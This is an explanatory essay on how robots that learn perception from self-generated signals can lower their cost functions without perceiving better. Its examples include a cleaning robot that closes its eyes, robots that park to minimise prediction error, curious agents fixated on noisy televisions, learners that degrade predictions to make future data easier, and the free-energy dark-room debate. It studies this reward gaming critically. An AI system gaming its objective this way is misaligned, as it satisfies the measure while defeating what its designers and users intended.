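# Cost-function hacking in robots that learn to perceive without external feedback

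## What a robot can go on when nobody checks its perception

A robot perceives by turning raw sensor output into a description of its surroundings that it can act on. Most machine perception systems learn to do this from examples that people have labelled. Less research has examined whether a robot could learn to do it without labels, outside rewards or anyone to correct its mistakes. Such a robot still needs a score for how good its perception is, and it has to compute that score from its own sensors and models. The score can often improve while perception stays the same or gets worse, which is called cost-function hacking.

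*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the plainest example, an imaginary office-cleaning robot that earns reward for not seeing any messes. The robot can earn the full reward either by cleaning or by closing its eyes. Its designers wanted a clean office, but they rewarded a view with no messes in it because the robot can observe the office only through its camera. The robot computes its objective from the same perception that the objective is meant to judge, and it also controls that perception.

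Two obvious repairs do not help much. Capping the reward stops a robot from chasing rare, enormous payoffs, but as Amodei and colleagues note, it does not stop the robot from closing its eyes to avoid seeing dirt, since that earns no more than a clean floor would. The other repair is to use a reward function that depends only on actions and observations and is equivalent to the true goal. Such a function always exists in theory, but it would have to account for things like whether the floor was dirty when the robot closed its eyes, and these long-term dependencies often make it too hard to use.

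A person could check a cleaning robot's work by looking at the office floor. If the robot's only task is to see well, it is much less clear what a person would look at to check it.

### Encoders, costs and where the error comes from

A colour camera with 320 by 320 pixels delivers about 307,000 numbers per frame. An encoder *E* turns this image *o* into an internal description, the representation *z* = *E*(*o*), and the rest of the robot works from *z* alone. *Learning to See through Action* (Zarifis, Filntisis and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach in simulated robot arms that learn to see without labels. A second network, the decoder *D*, reconstructs the image from the representation alone as *ô* = *D*(*z*). The system then computes its own score from the difference between *ô* and *o*, measured partly pixel by pixel and partly by perceptual likeness.

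That score is a cost function, the number that training reduces. A reward is a cost with the sign reversed. *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience* (Marblestone, Wayne and Kording, 2016) describes the crudest way of reducing a cost, sometimes called the "twiddle" algorithm. It changes one connection weight slightly, checks whether the cost fell, and continues in that direction if it did or tries the opposite direction if it did not. Gradient descent gets the same information for all the weights at once by calculating the slope of the cost *C* with respect to each weight *w*. It then moves every weight a small step downhill, *w* ← *w* − *η* ∂*C*/∂*w*, where *η* sets the step size. Because the slopes are calculated only from *C*, anything the designer had in mind but left out of *C* has no influence on any step.

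Learning methods differ in where *C* comes from. A person can label each input with the right answer, and the cost then measures how far the output misses it. A learner trained on reward instead gets a single number for how well things went and has to work out which of its outputs led to it. Labels and rewards that come from a person or an outside instrument are external feedback. A robot without external feedback has to use a self-generated learning signal, an error or reward that it computes from its own sensors and models. For example, it can predict the next video frame and compute the prediction error, the difference between its prediction and the frame that arrives. Marblestone and colleagues point out that this error can drive ordinary gradient descent just as a label would, because the next input serves as the target.

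*Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026), a review, describes "pretext tasks" such as filling in a hidden patch of an image. Nobody needs these tasks solved for their own sake, but solving them teaches a network something about how scenes are structured. A network can also learn to interpret one sensor's data by using another sensor's readings as the training signal. *Self-supervised Domain Adaptation for Visual 3D Pose Estimation of Nano-drone Racing Gates* (2026) cites obstacle detectors that learn from a robot's proximity sensors and odometry (its running estimate of its own movement), and networks that learn by estimating the sound a drone makes from a picture of it.

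Robots learn to perceive without external feedback mostly because supervision is scarce. *Robots Need More than VLA and World Models* (2026), a position paper (VLA stands for vision-language-action models), argues that robots still have very little usable supervision compared with the amount of physical behaviour in the world. *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026) asks how a robot should act to build a perception model from scratch, "without external intervention", and concludes that the learning has to be self-supervised. It adds that the model must account for the robot's own motion, because that motion determines what the sensors receive. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, treats this loop between acting and sensing as central to autonomy. Because its actions change what it senses, a robot also has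 more ways to lower its cost function than a program that learns from a fixed set of photographs.

### Checking perception by acting on it

Rich Sutton, a reinforcement learning researcher, argues in *Verification, The Key to AI* (2001) that a machine can build up knowledge and keep it correct only to the extent that it can check that knowledge without a person's help. He calls this the verification principle. His examples come from games. The chess program Deep Blue verifies that a move is good by searching through the positions that follow, but it scores those positions with a human-tuned formula that it never assesses. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program, does assess and improve its own scoring.

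In a companion note, Sutton (2001) uses a chair as his example for perception. A visual chair detector responds to certain shapes, but people still have to say which of the detected objects were chairs. He writes that a robot with routines for trying to sit, and a way to measure whether it succeeded, can correct its own recogniser of "sittable things" without human help. He contrasts this with the robots of the time, which could classify something as a doorway, fail to get through it, and learn nothing from the failure unless a person stepped in.

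He did not think this would be easy. Writing "There is a book on the table" takes a moment, but even a small part of verifying it involves the sights and touches of picking the book up. Having a procedure is also different from having a test of whether it worked, so a robot may have a good routine for getting to the lunchroom but no way to tell whether it has arrived.

*Some Basic Principles of Developmental Robotics* (Stoytchev, 2009) bases a research programme on Sutton's principle. Developmental robotics aims for robots to acquire their abilities through long interaction with the world, roughly as infants do, and Stoytchev's motto for it is "No verification, no learning". He complains that after almost thirty years of mobile robots, programmers still equated an obstacle with a short reading on a range sensor. This assumption fails outdoors because a laser range finder cannot tell grass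 from steel rods. A robot can test whether something is an obstacle by driving slowly into it and registering whether it gives way.

Stoytchev derives four further principles from verification:

- **Embodiment.** Verification requires actions, so the robot needs a body, and it must learn about the body by the same tests that it applies to everything else.
- **Subjectivity.** A robot can learn only what its own sensors, movements and history allow it to test. A blind robot cannot learn what red is.
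- **Grounding.** A successful test consists of an action and its observed outcome, repeated often enough to make luck an unlikely explanation.
- **Incremental development.** Exploration runs from the most verifiable parts of the world to the least, and attention goes to whatever is moderately predictable. Stoytchev cites an experiment in which 16-week-old infants paid more attention to a face on a screen when it responded imperfectly to their kicking than when it responded perfectly.

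The robot relies mostly on grounding its perception in the outcomes of its actions. If every check needed a further check, verification would never end, and Stoytchev says explicitly that grounding is meant to stop this regress. But the outcome of an action also reaches the robot through sensors. The sitting test still works because the pressure on the seat and the tilt of the body do not pass through the chair recogniser, and relabelling a cardboard box as a chair will not make it hold the robot's weight. Sitting is therefore an independent check, meaning a signal about the quality of perception that the learner cannot improve merely by changing the perception being judged.

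An independent check can still be incomplete. A recogniser that responds only to the one stool the robot has already sat on would never fail a sitting test, but it would miss every other chair. Much of what a robot sees has no comparable test. Sutton and Stoytchev also offer arguments rather than measurements, and Stoytchev presents his principles as guides to keep until they prove inadequate.

### Generic criteria for good perception

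Tests of this kind are slow, and someone has to design one for each thing the robot should recognise. It would be far more convenient to have a property that any good representation ought to have, whatever the robot and whatever the room. Marblestone and colleagues review many of the candidates, several of which came out of attempts to explain the brain's visual system. The main ones are these:

- **Predictability** rewards a small difference between what the system expected to sense and what it sensed.
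- **Sparseness** rewards a representation in which only a few units are active at any moment.
- **Slow change** rewards a representation that varies little from one moment to the next.
- **Compression** rewards a short description from which the system can still rebuild the input.
- **Information** rewards a representation that reveals a lot about the input, or about another part of the same scene. The usual measure is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.
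- **Agreement between senses** rewards a match between, for instance, the sound that vision predicts and the sound that the microphones pick up.

Each of these is a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that stands in for accurate and useful perception. Sparseness is a reasonable proxy because a scene contains only a few of the objects that could exist, and slow change is reasonable because objects tend to persist and seldom move abruptly. A good representation should therefore be sparse and change slowly, but the cost function can measure only these two properties, and a poor representation can have them too.

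If an encoder produces the same output whatever is in front of the camera, that output never changes and is perfectly predictable. Two senses that both behave this way never disagree, and if the constant output is zero, it is as sparse as a representation can get. Engineers call this collapse. It is the purest case of a degenerate solution, a setting of the system that scores at or near the optimum of the cost function but is useless. Compression avoids collapse only because it requires that the input can be rebuilt from its description. Without that requirement, the shortest description would be an empty one.

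Mutual information does rule out the constant, which carries no information about anything. But it counts every bit alike, so bits about the flicker of a ceiling light count as much as bits about the top of a staircase. Marblestone and colleagues object more broadly that they see no reason to assume a generic unsupervised algorithm, however powerful, would learn the particular things an animal needs to know, since some of these are statistically faint but matter enormously. They hypothesize that evolution supplies more specific cost functions, some of them built on inborn detectors.

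Engineers usually add a regulariser, a term in the cost function that penalises the unwanted solution. A regulariser blocks the degenerate solutions its designer thought of.

### Two routes to a good score

A robot's average cost depends on how it encodes its input and on which inputs it encounters. Training lowers the average of *C*(*o*; *θ*), where *θ* is the encoder's weights and *o* ranges over the images the robot encounters when it acts according to its policy *π*. Changing either *θ* or *π* can lead to a degenerate solution. The encoder can discard whatever makes its input difficult, or the robot can turn towards a blank wall and leave the encoder unchanged. A network that trains on a fixed set of photographs can adjust only *θ*.

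The robot arms of Zarifis and colleagues use both routes. One part of the system forecasts the next representation, and its error never adjusts the encoder, so the encoder cannot learn to make forecasting easier by producing less informative representations. The arms, however, are rewarded for movements whose results the system forecasts badly. Large movements tend to change the representation a lot and so produce large errors, informative or not. The researchers therefore tried rewarding only error above the level that a second, slowly updated predictor forecast.

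To test whether vision had improved, the researchers rendered 3,000 images from random robot positions, so the arms had no influence over which images were used. On these images, the corrected reward gave a reconstruction error 14.5 per cent lower than a reward for hard-to-reconstruct images alone, while the uncorrected version's error was 6.8 per cent lower. The test rules out cheating by the action route, because the arms did not choose the images. It is weaker against the encoding route, because reconstruction error is itself a proxy for good vision, and a small object that covers few pixels barely affects it. Only the researchers had this test, so the arms could not have used it to notice that something had gone wrong.

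*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) reduces the action route to a problem small enough to work out by hand. A learner predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero, and is scored by its squared error. If it couldn't influence the numbers, its best prediction would be zero for both. But whenever its prediction for the second number exceeds 0.5, the first number loses all its randomness on the next round. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected error on the second number and removes the whole variance *σ*² from the first, so it lowers the total expected error whenever *σ*² is greater than 0.25.

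Learners trained with plain gradient descent did not give up accuracy in one round to make the next one easier, because each update responds only to the current error. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop that trains several learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst with copies of the best. Many learners then made bad predictions that made the next round easier, although the cost function had not changed. Moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier interference, fixed the problem in this experiment but worked poorly in a more realistic simulation of news recommendation. A robot that does not hack its cost function under one training method may therefore start doing so under another, even if the cost function stays the same.

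Neither route requires intent, because gradient descent follows a slope and the outer loop copies whatever scored well. Amodei and colleagues write that, from the agent's side, such an exploit is "not a bug, but simply how the environment works". The pattern also occurs in animals. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning*, a brief from a Georgetown University research centre, describes a captive dolphin in Mississippi whose handlers gave it fish for bringing them trash. The dolphin began storing trash in a corner of its habitat and tearing off small pieces to exchange for one fish each.

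"Cost-function hacking" is not an established term, so anyone looking for the research will have to use other names. People who train encoders write about "trivial solutions" and "collapse". In work on artificial curiosity, a "noisy television" is a source of endless surprise from which nothing can be learned. In AI safety, the general term is "reward hacking". "Wireheading" means tampering with the mechanism that delivers the reward, and a "delusion box" is a test environment in which an agent can distort its own perception. Krueger and colleagues use "specification problem" for a gap between the performance measure and what its designers meant. In economics, Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

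## A robot that learns to be predictable, and stands still

A robot that trains on its own prediction error can lower that error by predicting better or by acting so that there is less to predict. In the early 2000s, Der and Liebscher's *True autonomy from self-organized adaptivity* described small wheeled robots that learned by changing how they acted. Der and Liebscher hoped to go much further, with an objective entirely internal to the robot that would get it moving, lead it to perceive its surroundings, and teach it to treat a ball differently from other objects because a ball reacts differently to the robot's actions. They called this a dream and openly described where its simplest version goes wrong.

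### Why doing nothing scores best

At each time step *t* the robot has a list of sensor readings *x*(*t*). A controller with adjustable weights *c* turns the readings into a motor command, and a model predicts the next readings as *x*(*t*) + *M*, where *M* is the forecast change. The cost function is the squared prediction error:

*E* = ‖*x*(*t*+1) − *x*(*t*) − *M*‖²

Gradient descent on *E* adjusts the controller. It could also adjust the model, but Der and Liebscher set *M* to zero in these experiments. The model then predicts that the readings will not change, so *E* is the sum of the squared changes in the readings from one step to the next. If one sensor's reading goes from 0.3 to 0.4 and another's goes from 0.5 to 0.3, *E* is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05.

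A parked robot in a room where nothing moves gets the same readings at every step, so its *E* is zero apart from sensor noise. A squared error cannot go below zero, so no way of driving can achieve a lower *E* than parking. A better model could also reduce a moving robot's error, but slipping wheels would keep it above zero. Der and Liebscher considered two other internal objectives, keeping the sensor readings moderately complex and staying in states where the robot remains controllable. They found that "do nothing" was a trivial solution to those as well.

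So they gave the robot a constant forward speed and let it learn only how to steer. The robot was a Khepera, a miniature machine with eight infrared sensors. A single artificial neuron set its turning speed to tanh(Σ *c*ᵢ*x*ᵢ), where tanh maps any number to between −1 and 1. To find which way to change the weights *c*ᵢ, the program added a small oscillation *h* to the neuron's input and applied the rule Δ*c*ᵢ = −*ε* *x*ᵢ*hE*, where *ε* is the learning rate and *E* is the error. If the error tends to be large when the oscillation turns the robot left, the weights shift towards steering right.

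Within a few minutes, starting with no reaction to its sensors at all, the Khepera learned several behaviours:

- **Wall following.** The robot soon learned to drive along the inside of a circular wall measuring roughly 80 cm. Some 200 steps later, at 2 cm a step, the researchers moved it to the outside of a smaller circle of roughly 60 cm, where it adapted quickly and kept going for another 400 steps or so. A disturbance then shifted it to following the wall more closely, which proved completely stable.
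- **Ball balancing.** A person held a table tennis ball in front of the moving robot. After about 40 cm of travel the robot could keep the ball between its front sensors by itself, provided it was fast enough to keep up, and its weights settled after about 40 steps.
- **Ball balancing with a damaged sensor.** With its right front sensor damaged, the robot still learned to balance the ball.

In each case the robot drove in a way that kept its readings steady. A robot that runs parallel to a wall senses the wall at a constant distance, and a ball that stays between the front sensors gives them constant readings. The damaged sensor did little harm because the robot learns a weight for every sensor from scratch, without assuming what each one measures. Der and Liebscher show individual runs without success rates, so it is hard to tell how reliably any of this happened.

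Nobody labelled anything or gave the robot a reward, but people set up the training so that steady readings would come from useful behaviour. Someone held the ball in place, and someone repeatedly started the robot at a convenient angle to the wall. The criterion favoured steady infrared readings, which would also occur far from any object, so a robot circling on an empty floor would score as well as one balancing a ball.

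### Running the prediction backwards

Der and Liebscher wanted the learning to produce the drive to move as well. They kept the prediction error but reversed the direction of time. After each step, a backward model reconstructs the earlier readings from the later ones. The cost, which they call the time-loop error, *F*, is the squared difference between the true and reconstructed earlier readings.

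A robot with one reading, its own forward velocity *x*, is enough to show how this works. Suppose the controller sets the next velocity to *c* times the current one, and slipping wheels add some noise *ξ*:

*x*(*t*+1) = *c* *x*(*t*) + *ξ*

The backward model undoes the multiplication by dividing by *c*, which gives *x*(*t*+1)/*c* = *x*(*t*) + *ξ*/*c*. The reconstruction is therefore off by *ξ*/*c*, and

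*F* = *ξ*²/*c*²

The slope of *F* with respect to *c* is −2*ξ*²/*c*³, which is negative for every positive *c*, so every step of gradient descent raises *c*. The table below shows the results for a squared noise of 0.01, with the forward error calculated for a model that has the correct value of *c*.

| *c* | Effect on a small velocity | Forward prediction error | Time-loop error *F* |
|---|---|---|---|
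| 0.5 | Halves at each step | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 1 | Persists | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | Doubles at each step | 0.01 | 0.0025 |

While *c* is below 1, any velocity dies away and the robot stays at rest. But learning keeps raising *c*, and once *c* passes 1, rest is no longer stable. At *c* = 2, if a slip gives the robot a velocity of 0.1, that velocity grows to 0.2, then 0.4, then 0.8. The robot starts moving, and only the noise determines whether it goes forwards or backwards.

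This gets rid of the do-nothing solution, but *F* doesn't measure how well the robot predicts. Between *c* = 0.5 and *c* = 2, *F* falls sixteenfold while the forward prediction error stays the same. The wheels slip as much as before, and the robot can't predict when they will slip any better. The controller has only amplified the velocity, so the backward model divides the same noise by a larger *c*.

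*F* also has no minimum at any finite *c*, so in the linear model *c* keeps rising, though ever more slowly, and the velocity grows without limit. Der and Liebscher's actual controller avoids this because its neuron saturates. Near the top of the tanh curve, quite different inputs give almost the same output, so the earlier velocity becomes hard to reconstruct. For a neuron with output *y*, the time-loop error is roughly *ξ*²/(*c*²(1 − *y*²)²), which rises steeply as *y* approaches 1 or −1. Their learning rule stops raising *c* once 2*cxy* = 1. If the neuron has no bias, that happens at *c* ≈ 1.19 and a velocity of about 0.65, where 1 is the highest speed the neuron can command.

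With a squared noise of 0.01, *F* at that point is about 0.021, twice its value when the robot was at rest with *c* = 1. The rule overshoots because it calculates the slope with the current velocity held fixed, so it doesn't account for how a higher *c* will make the robot go faster and saturate the neuron. The same omission kept the plain gradient learners of Krueger and colleagues from interfering with their own future data. Here it lets a robot leave a degenerate solution by moving to a worse value of its own cost function.

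The robot does not settle at this speed, because it also learns a bias, a constant added to the neuron's input. The learning rule always pushes the bias against the current direction of travel, so the robot drives one way for a while and then reverses. Collisions make it reverse almost at once, because the size of each learning step depends on the squared difference between the commanded velocity and the velocity measured at the wheels. This difference jumps when the robot hits something. Der and Liebscher report that their robots got out of corners this way in nearly any environment, and that an uninformed observer would say the robot felt obstacles through its wheels. Anything else that impeded the wheels would cause the same response.

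### What the camera robot did not have to learn

Der and Liebscher came closest to studying learned perception with the larger Pioneer robot, which had a camera, but they programmed most of the perception themselves. Before any learning took place, one program sorted every pixel by whether it had the ball's colour and shrank the result to a 32 by 32 image. Another calculated the ball's velocity across the image. The robot was supposed to discover that balls are special, but these programs left little except the ball in its input. Der and Liebscher also decided that one neuron would control forward speed and receive the ball's vertical velocity, while another would control turning and receive the image.

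For turning, the cost was the squared change in the ball's horizontal velocity over a short interval. The velocity signal drops to zero as soon as the ball leaves the picture. The robot incurs a penalty at that moment, but the cost then stays at zero for as long as the ball is out of view. The robot can therefore get a perfect score from then on by looking away for good, like the cleaning robot that closes its eyes.

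The forward drive worked on the Pioneer as it had on the Khepera, and after some minutes the robot began to react to the ball and could sometimes follow it. Der and Liebscher say its ball control was not as good as the Khepera's, and they blame the way they estimated the gradient. By their account, the Pioneer responded too slowly for the wobble method, and the substitute worked only if the trainer moved the ball in a suitable way. They call this a technicality, not a flaw in the general approach. That may be true of the steering, but better gradients would not have taught the robot to pick out the ball, because the cost function did not depend on whether it did.

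### From homeokinesis to predictive information

Der and Liebscher place the time-loop error within homeokinesis, a counterpart of homeostasis for systems that keep moving instead of holding a fixed state. In *Artificial Life from the Principle of Homeokinesis*, Der (2008) trained two neural networks, a controller and a "self model", on the time-loop error. Der and Martius wrote a book on self-organizing robots, *The Playful Machine*.

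Researchers still use the method. *Generation of Diverse and Functional Robot Designs using Superquadrics Parametrisation and Quality-Diversity* (Le Goff, Smith and Hart, 2026) describes homeokinesis as a balance between predictability and sensitivity, which is how much the readings change in response to an action. According to the paper, a robot that maximises only predictability stays still, and one that maximises only sensitivity moves chaotically. The paper uses homeokinetic controllers to test many computer-generated robot bodies, because such a controller can get almost any body moving within a single trial. Each body's score is the share of 256 floor tiles that the robot visits. This is a sensible external measure of whether a body can get around, but it doesn't depend on whether the robot can tell where it is.

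A related line of work replaces the time-loop error with predictive information, the mutual information between a robot's past and future sensor readings. Zahedi, Martius and Ay (2013), in *Linear combination of one-step predictive information with an external reward*, use the version that covers a single time step:

*I*(*S*ₜ; *S*ₜ₊₁) = *H*(*S*ₜ₊₁) − *H*(*S*ₜ₊₁ | *S*ₜ)

*H* is entropy, the average uncertainty about a reading. The first term is large when the readings vary widely, and the second subtracts the uncertainty that remains about the next reading given the current one. Take a sensor with four possible readings. If the robot stands still and the reading never changes, both terms are zero. If the readings are random and equally likely, each term is 2 bits and they cancel. If the robot turns steadily on the spot and the four readings repeat in a fixed order, the first term is 2 bits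 and the second is zero, so the robot scores the full 2 bits.

The criterion therefore rules out both parking and pure noise, which is an improvement on *E*. But mutual information stays the same under any one-to-one relabelling of the readings, and this is a serious gap in a criterion of good perception. If someone swapped the labels for "wall ahead" and "open door" throughout, the turning robot would still score 2 bits. *Human Perception of Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* (2020) mentions this property as a convenience, because the robot compares its sensor channels without anyone having to define what they mean.

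Zahedi and colleagues also tested whether predictive information helps a robot learn a task for which it gets an ordinary reward. In one task, a cart has to swing a pole upright and balance it. They chose it because the two goals conflict, since a well-balanced pole hardly moves and its angle therefore carries almost no predictive information. After also testing a six-legged walking task and a third, deliberately difficult one, they concluded that adding predictive information to the reward is "not generally recommended". It greatly sped up learning only on hard tasks, and the final performance was worse. Rewarding predictable variety can help a robot explore, but it often doesn't reflect how well the robot does the task.

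### Lively movement and better perception

Exploring, reacting to obstacles and escaping from corners are weak evidence that a robot has begun to perceive its surroundings, as some robots from the same tradition show. In *The sensorimotor loop as a dynamical system*, Sándor, Jahn and colleagues (2015) simulated a barrel-shaped robot whose actuator is controlled by one neuron that senses only the robot's own body. The robot rolls in several regular patterns and explores when given a suitably timed signal. It has no sensor for anything outside itself, so its exploring cannot reflect a better view of the world.

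*Self-organized control for musculoskeletal robots* (2016) removes the learning. Its controller stores recent sensor readings and calculates its own connections from them, with two adjustable settings and, in the paper's words, "no specific goal, no target signal, no learning". The robot still goes through many different oscillating movements before it settles into one, and sometimes it never settles. Feedback between body and controller can therefore produce a long run of varied behaviour by itself.

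Later work makes more modest use of these rules. To explore more efficiently, *DEP-RL* (2022) uses differential extrinsic plasticity, a rule from Der and Martius that strengthens connections between movements and sensor readings that change together. The rule receives only readings related to the actuators. A separate learner, trained on an external reward for good movements, determines what the body should achieve. *MSK-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for simulated bodies with muscles, includes this combination as a baseline and reports that it finds working gaits much faster than random trial movements do.

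Movement still matters to perception. A robot that never moves cannot carry out the tests that Sutton and Stoytchev had in mind, such as driving slowly into something to see whether it gives way. But the robot would also need to record a guess about the object before the test and compare it with the outcome afterwards. The Pioneer reverses when its wheels slip, but it makes no such guess before the collision.

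### The dark-room problem

A problem like that of the parked robot also arises in theories of the brain. The free-energy principle, developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, holds that living things perceive and act in ways that keep surprise low. Surprise here means the improbability of a sensation, measured as −log *p*, and free energy is an upper limit on it that the organism can calculate. Critics asked why animals do not then find a dark, quiet room and stay there. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses this question as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark).

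Thornton starts with an agent that does not interpret its sensations and judges how probable each one is only by how often it occurs. Such an agent should block its senses or go to the least stimulating place it can find. Friston replies that this confuses two quantities. A dark room minimises *H*(*s*), the variability of the sensations, but an organism minimises *H*(*s* | *m*), its average surprise given its model *m*. An animal whose model predicts a rich and changing world will find a dark room very surprising and leave.

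Suppose a robot's model gives darkness a probability of 0.01 and divides the remaining 0.99 equally among four lit views. Each moment in the dark then produces −log₂ 0.01, or about 6.6 bits of surprise, while a lit view produces about 2 bits, so the robot should leave. If the model instead gives darkness a probability of 0.99 and each lit view 0.0025, darkness produces about 0.01 bits and a lit view about 8.6, so the robot should stay. Friston accepts this consequence and points out that some animals have evolved to live in caves.

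The reply solves the problem as critics first stated it, and *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* calls that problem a misapprehension about the word "surprise". But both robots in the example minimise the same quantity, and their behaviour differs entirely because of the probabilities that someone put into the model. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems*, which also accepts the reply, states explicitly that the minimum of free energy depends on whether the agent is given preferences. The preferences then determine behaviour that the criterion was supposed to determine.

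Thornton makes this objection with four imaginary robots that film football matches. All of them minimise surprise, but each calculates probabilities differently, and each sees a patch of pink pixels:

- **MIN1** uses the way light falls on solid objects. It moves about to get a sharper outline of the patch and crashes into a barrier.
- **MIN2** uses the statistics of the image itself, finds a picture made of blobs unsurprising, and does nothing.
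- **MIN3** uses local texture and finds plain pink improbable. It wanders off and ends up in a back room looking at a tartan flag.
- **MIN4** uses events in the world much as people understand them. It recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees.

Only MIN4 perceives what is there, because it already has the kind of understanding a learning robot is meant to acquire. Friston answers that only one of these robots will have the lowest average free energy, and that evolution or a designer would select it. Evolution does test animals from outside, since those with bad models tend to die. But a robot learning without external feedback has no such test, and a designer who picks the best of the four is providing external feedback.

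The debate returned in 2020, when *The Dark Room Problem*, by Sun and Firestone, argued that explaining behaviour by an organism's predictions about itself is either false or trivially true. If people leave dark rooms because they predict that they will leave, the same explanation would fit anything they did. Hunger does not explain why they leave either, because someone lying in the dark can predict quite accurately that they will get hungrier. Sun and Firestone also point out that an agent can always remove a mismatch by changing the prediction instead of acting. If a robot's model kept learning, then after long enough in the dark it would give darkness a high probability, and the 6.6 bits of surprise would shrink towards zero, unless an engineer had prevented learning from changing the original probability.

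Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark reply in *Controlled Optimism* that organisms need "optimistic" predictions, such as that their blood sugar will be adequate, and act to make them come true. They say the theory remains testable because, once one specifies an organism, its surroundings and its initial expectations, everything else has to follow from minimising long-term prediction error. Sun and Firestone answer in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* that calling a prediction optimistic already presupposes what the organism wants. They imagine a "Homeostatic Room" with an intravenous drip and a thermostat, which would meet every bodily expectation but which people would still leave.

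The dark-room objection is still disputed. Lundh (2026), in the book review *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, thinks it misses its target because human models include a preference for light. He is less convinced that such preferences should be called beliefs about what is likely, particularly in bacteria. For robot design, where the preference comes from matters more than what it is called. An engineer can write a preference for varied, well-lit scenes into a robot's model, and this will keep the robot out of dark rooms. But the preference is still about sensations, so looking at a tartan flag might satisfy it.

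Seth, Millidge and colleagues, in *Curious Inferences*, offer a reply that depends less on listing good outcomes in advance. An agent that minimises the free energy it expects over a long future has a reason to gather information now, because what it learns will reduce later errors. Their formula includes a term for expected information gain, which can outweigh a temporary rise in prediction error and lead the agent to leave the dark room. Sun and Firestone answer that the reply leaves the length of that future unspecified, whether a day or a lifetime. An engineer would have to choose it, and a robot with a short enough horizon would still stay in the room, while a longer horizon would make it seek out things it cannot yet predict.

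## Robots rewarded for surprise or for learning

If minimising prediction error makes a robot stay somewhere predictable, such as a dark room, one remedy is to reward it for inputs that it predicts badly. The robot soon learns to predict the darkness perfectly and gets no more reward for staying there. Researchers call this artificial curiosity. The robot's world model trains to reduce its prediction error, while the policy, which chooses the actions, seeks out situations where that error is high. When this works, the policy keeps finding new things for the model to learn. The degenerate solution is to find something that the model can never learn to predict and keep watching it.

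### Surprise and the noisy television

*Curiosity driven reinforcement learning for motion planning on humanoids* (Frank, Leitner and colleagues, 2014) traces artificial curiosity to Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose first curious agent, in 1991, earned more reward the less predictable its environment was. His second paper that year based the reward on learning progress instead, because the first agent had a reason to fixate on inherently unpredictable things. Even so, SAIL, which may have been the first curious robot in hardware, was rewarded for error. It turned its head back and forth and earned more reward the worse its perceptual model reconstructed its sensor readings.

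Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, describe how a robot rewarded for surprise could behave in an ordinary room. It might discover that running fast into a wall makes it bounce off unpredictably, and then keep doing it. The bounce obeys the laws of mechanics, but the robot would need detailed knowledge of its own body and the wall to predict it. An event can therefore surprise a robot endlessly without being random, if the robot's learner is too simple to predict it or the robot cannot sense its causes.

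The usual illustration is now a television, an example researchers generally credit to Burda and colleagues. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), they put a television in a simulated maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. Curious agents then took much longer to learn to reach the goal, although some still learned to do so with enough training.

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, write the problem down by splitting the next observation *o*′ into two parts:

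*o*′ = *g*(*s*′, *a*) + *ε*

The first part, *g*, depends on the next state of the world *s*′ and the action *a*, so a model can learn it from more data. The second part, *ε*, is noise unrelated to how the world works, and no amount of data makes it predictable. The prediction error mixes the two, and the robot cannot tell from the error's size alone which part caused it.

### Rewarding the fall in error

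Suppose a robot can watch either a repeating pattern or pure noise. As the robot learns, its error on the pattern falls from 1.0 to 0.1, but its error on the noise stays at 1.0.

| Look | Error on pattern | Error on noise | Fall in error, pattern | Fall in error, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 |
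| 5 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

If the reward is the error, the robot earns 100 from 100 looks at the noise but only 11.6 from 100 looks at the pattern, so it does best by never learning anything. If the reward is the fall in error, the robot earns a total of 0.9 from the pattern and nothing from the noise. After the fourth look it earns nothing from either, so it has a reason to look for something else.

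The errors in the table are long-run averages, which a real robot does not have. Its error might be 1.2 on one look at the noise and 0.8 on the next, which would count as progress of 0.4. The robot can average over many looks to remove these chance differences, but it then takes longer to notice real progress.

### The robot on the play mat

Oudeyer and his co-authors built this averaging into a method called Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity. The robot stores each experience as a list of numbers that gives its sensor readings, the action it chose and what it sensed next. At first all experiences belong to a single region. Whenever a region holds more than a set number of them (250 in these experiments), the program splits it in two by cutting one sensor or motor dimension at one value. It chooses the cut that minimizes the variance of outcomes within the two halves, weighting each half by the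 number of experiences it contains.

Each region has its own predictor and its own list of past errors. The robot averages roughly the last 25 errors in that list and compares this average with the one from 15 predictions earlier:

progress = earlier average error − current average error

To choose an action, the robot lists candidate actions, finds the region each one falls into and takes the action whose region has shown the most progress recently. It sometimes acts at random instead, so that it also collects experience in other regions.

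In the first test, a simulated two-wheeled robot could emit sounds near a toy. One frequency range made the toy move at random, a second made it stop, and a third made it jump to the robot. The robot had to predict its distance from the toy. This was easy after a jump, because the distance was always close to zero. When the toy was stopped, the distance depended on the robot's wheel speeds, and this relationship took longer to learn, while the toy's random movement had no pattern to learn.

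The robot started with no information about any of this, or even about the difference between sound and wheel speed. For about 250 steps it tried everything equally often. It then concentrated on making the toy jump, and later on the sounds that stopped the toy, while mostly avoiding the sounds that made the toy move at random.

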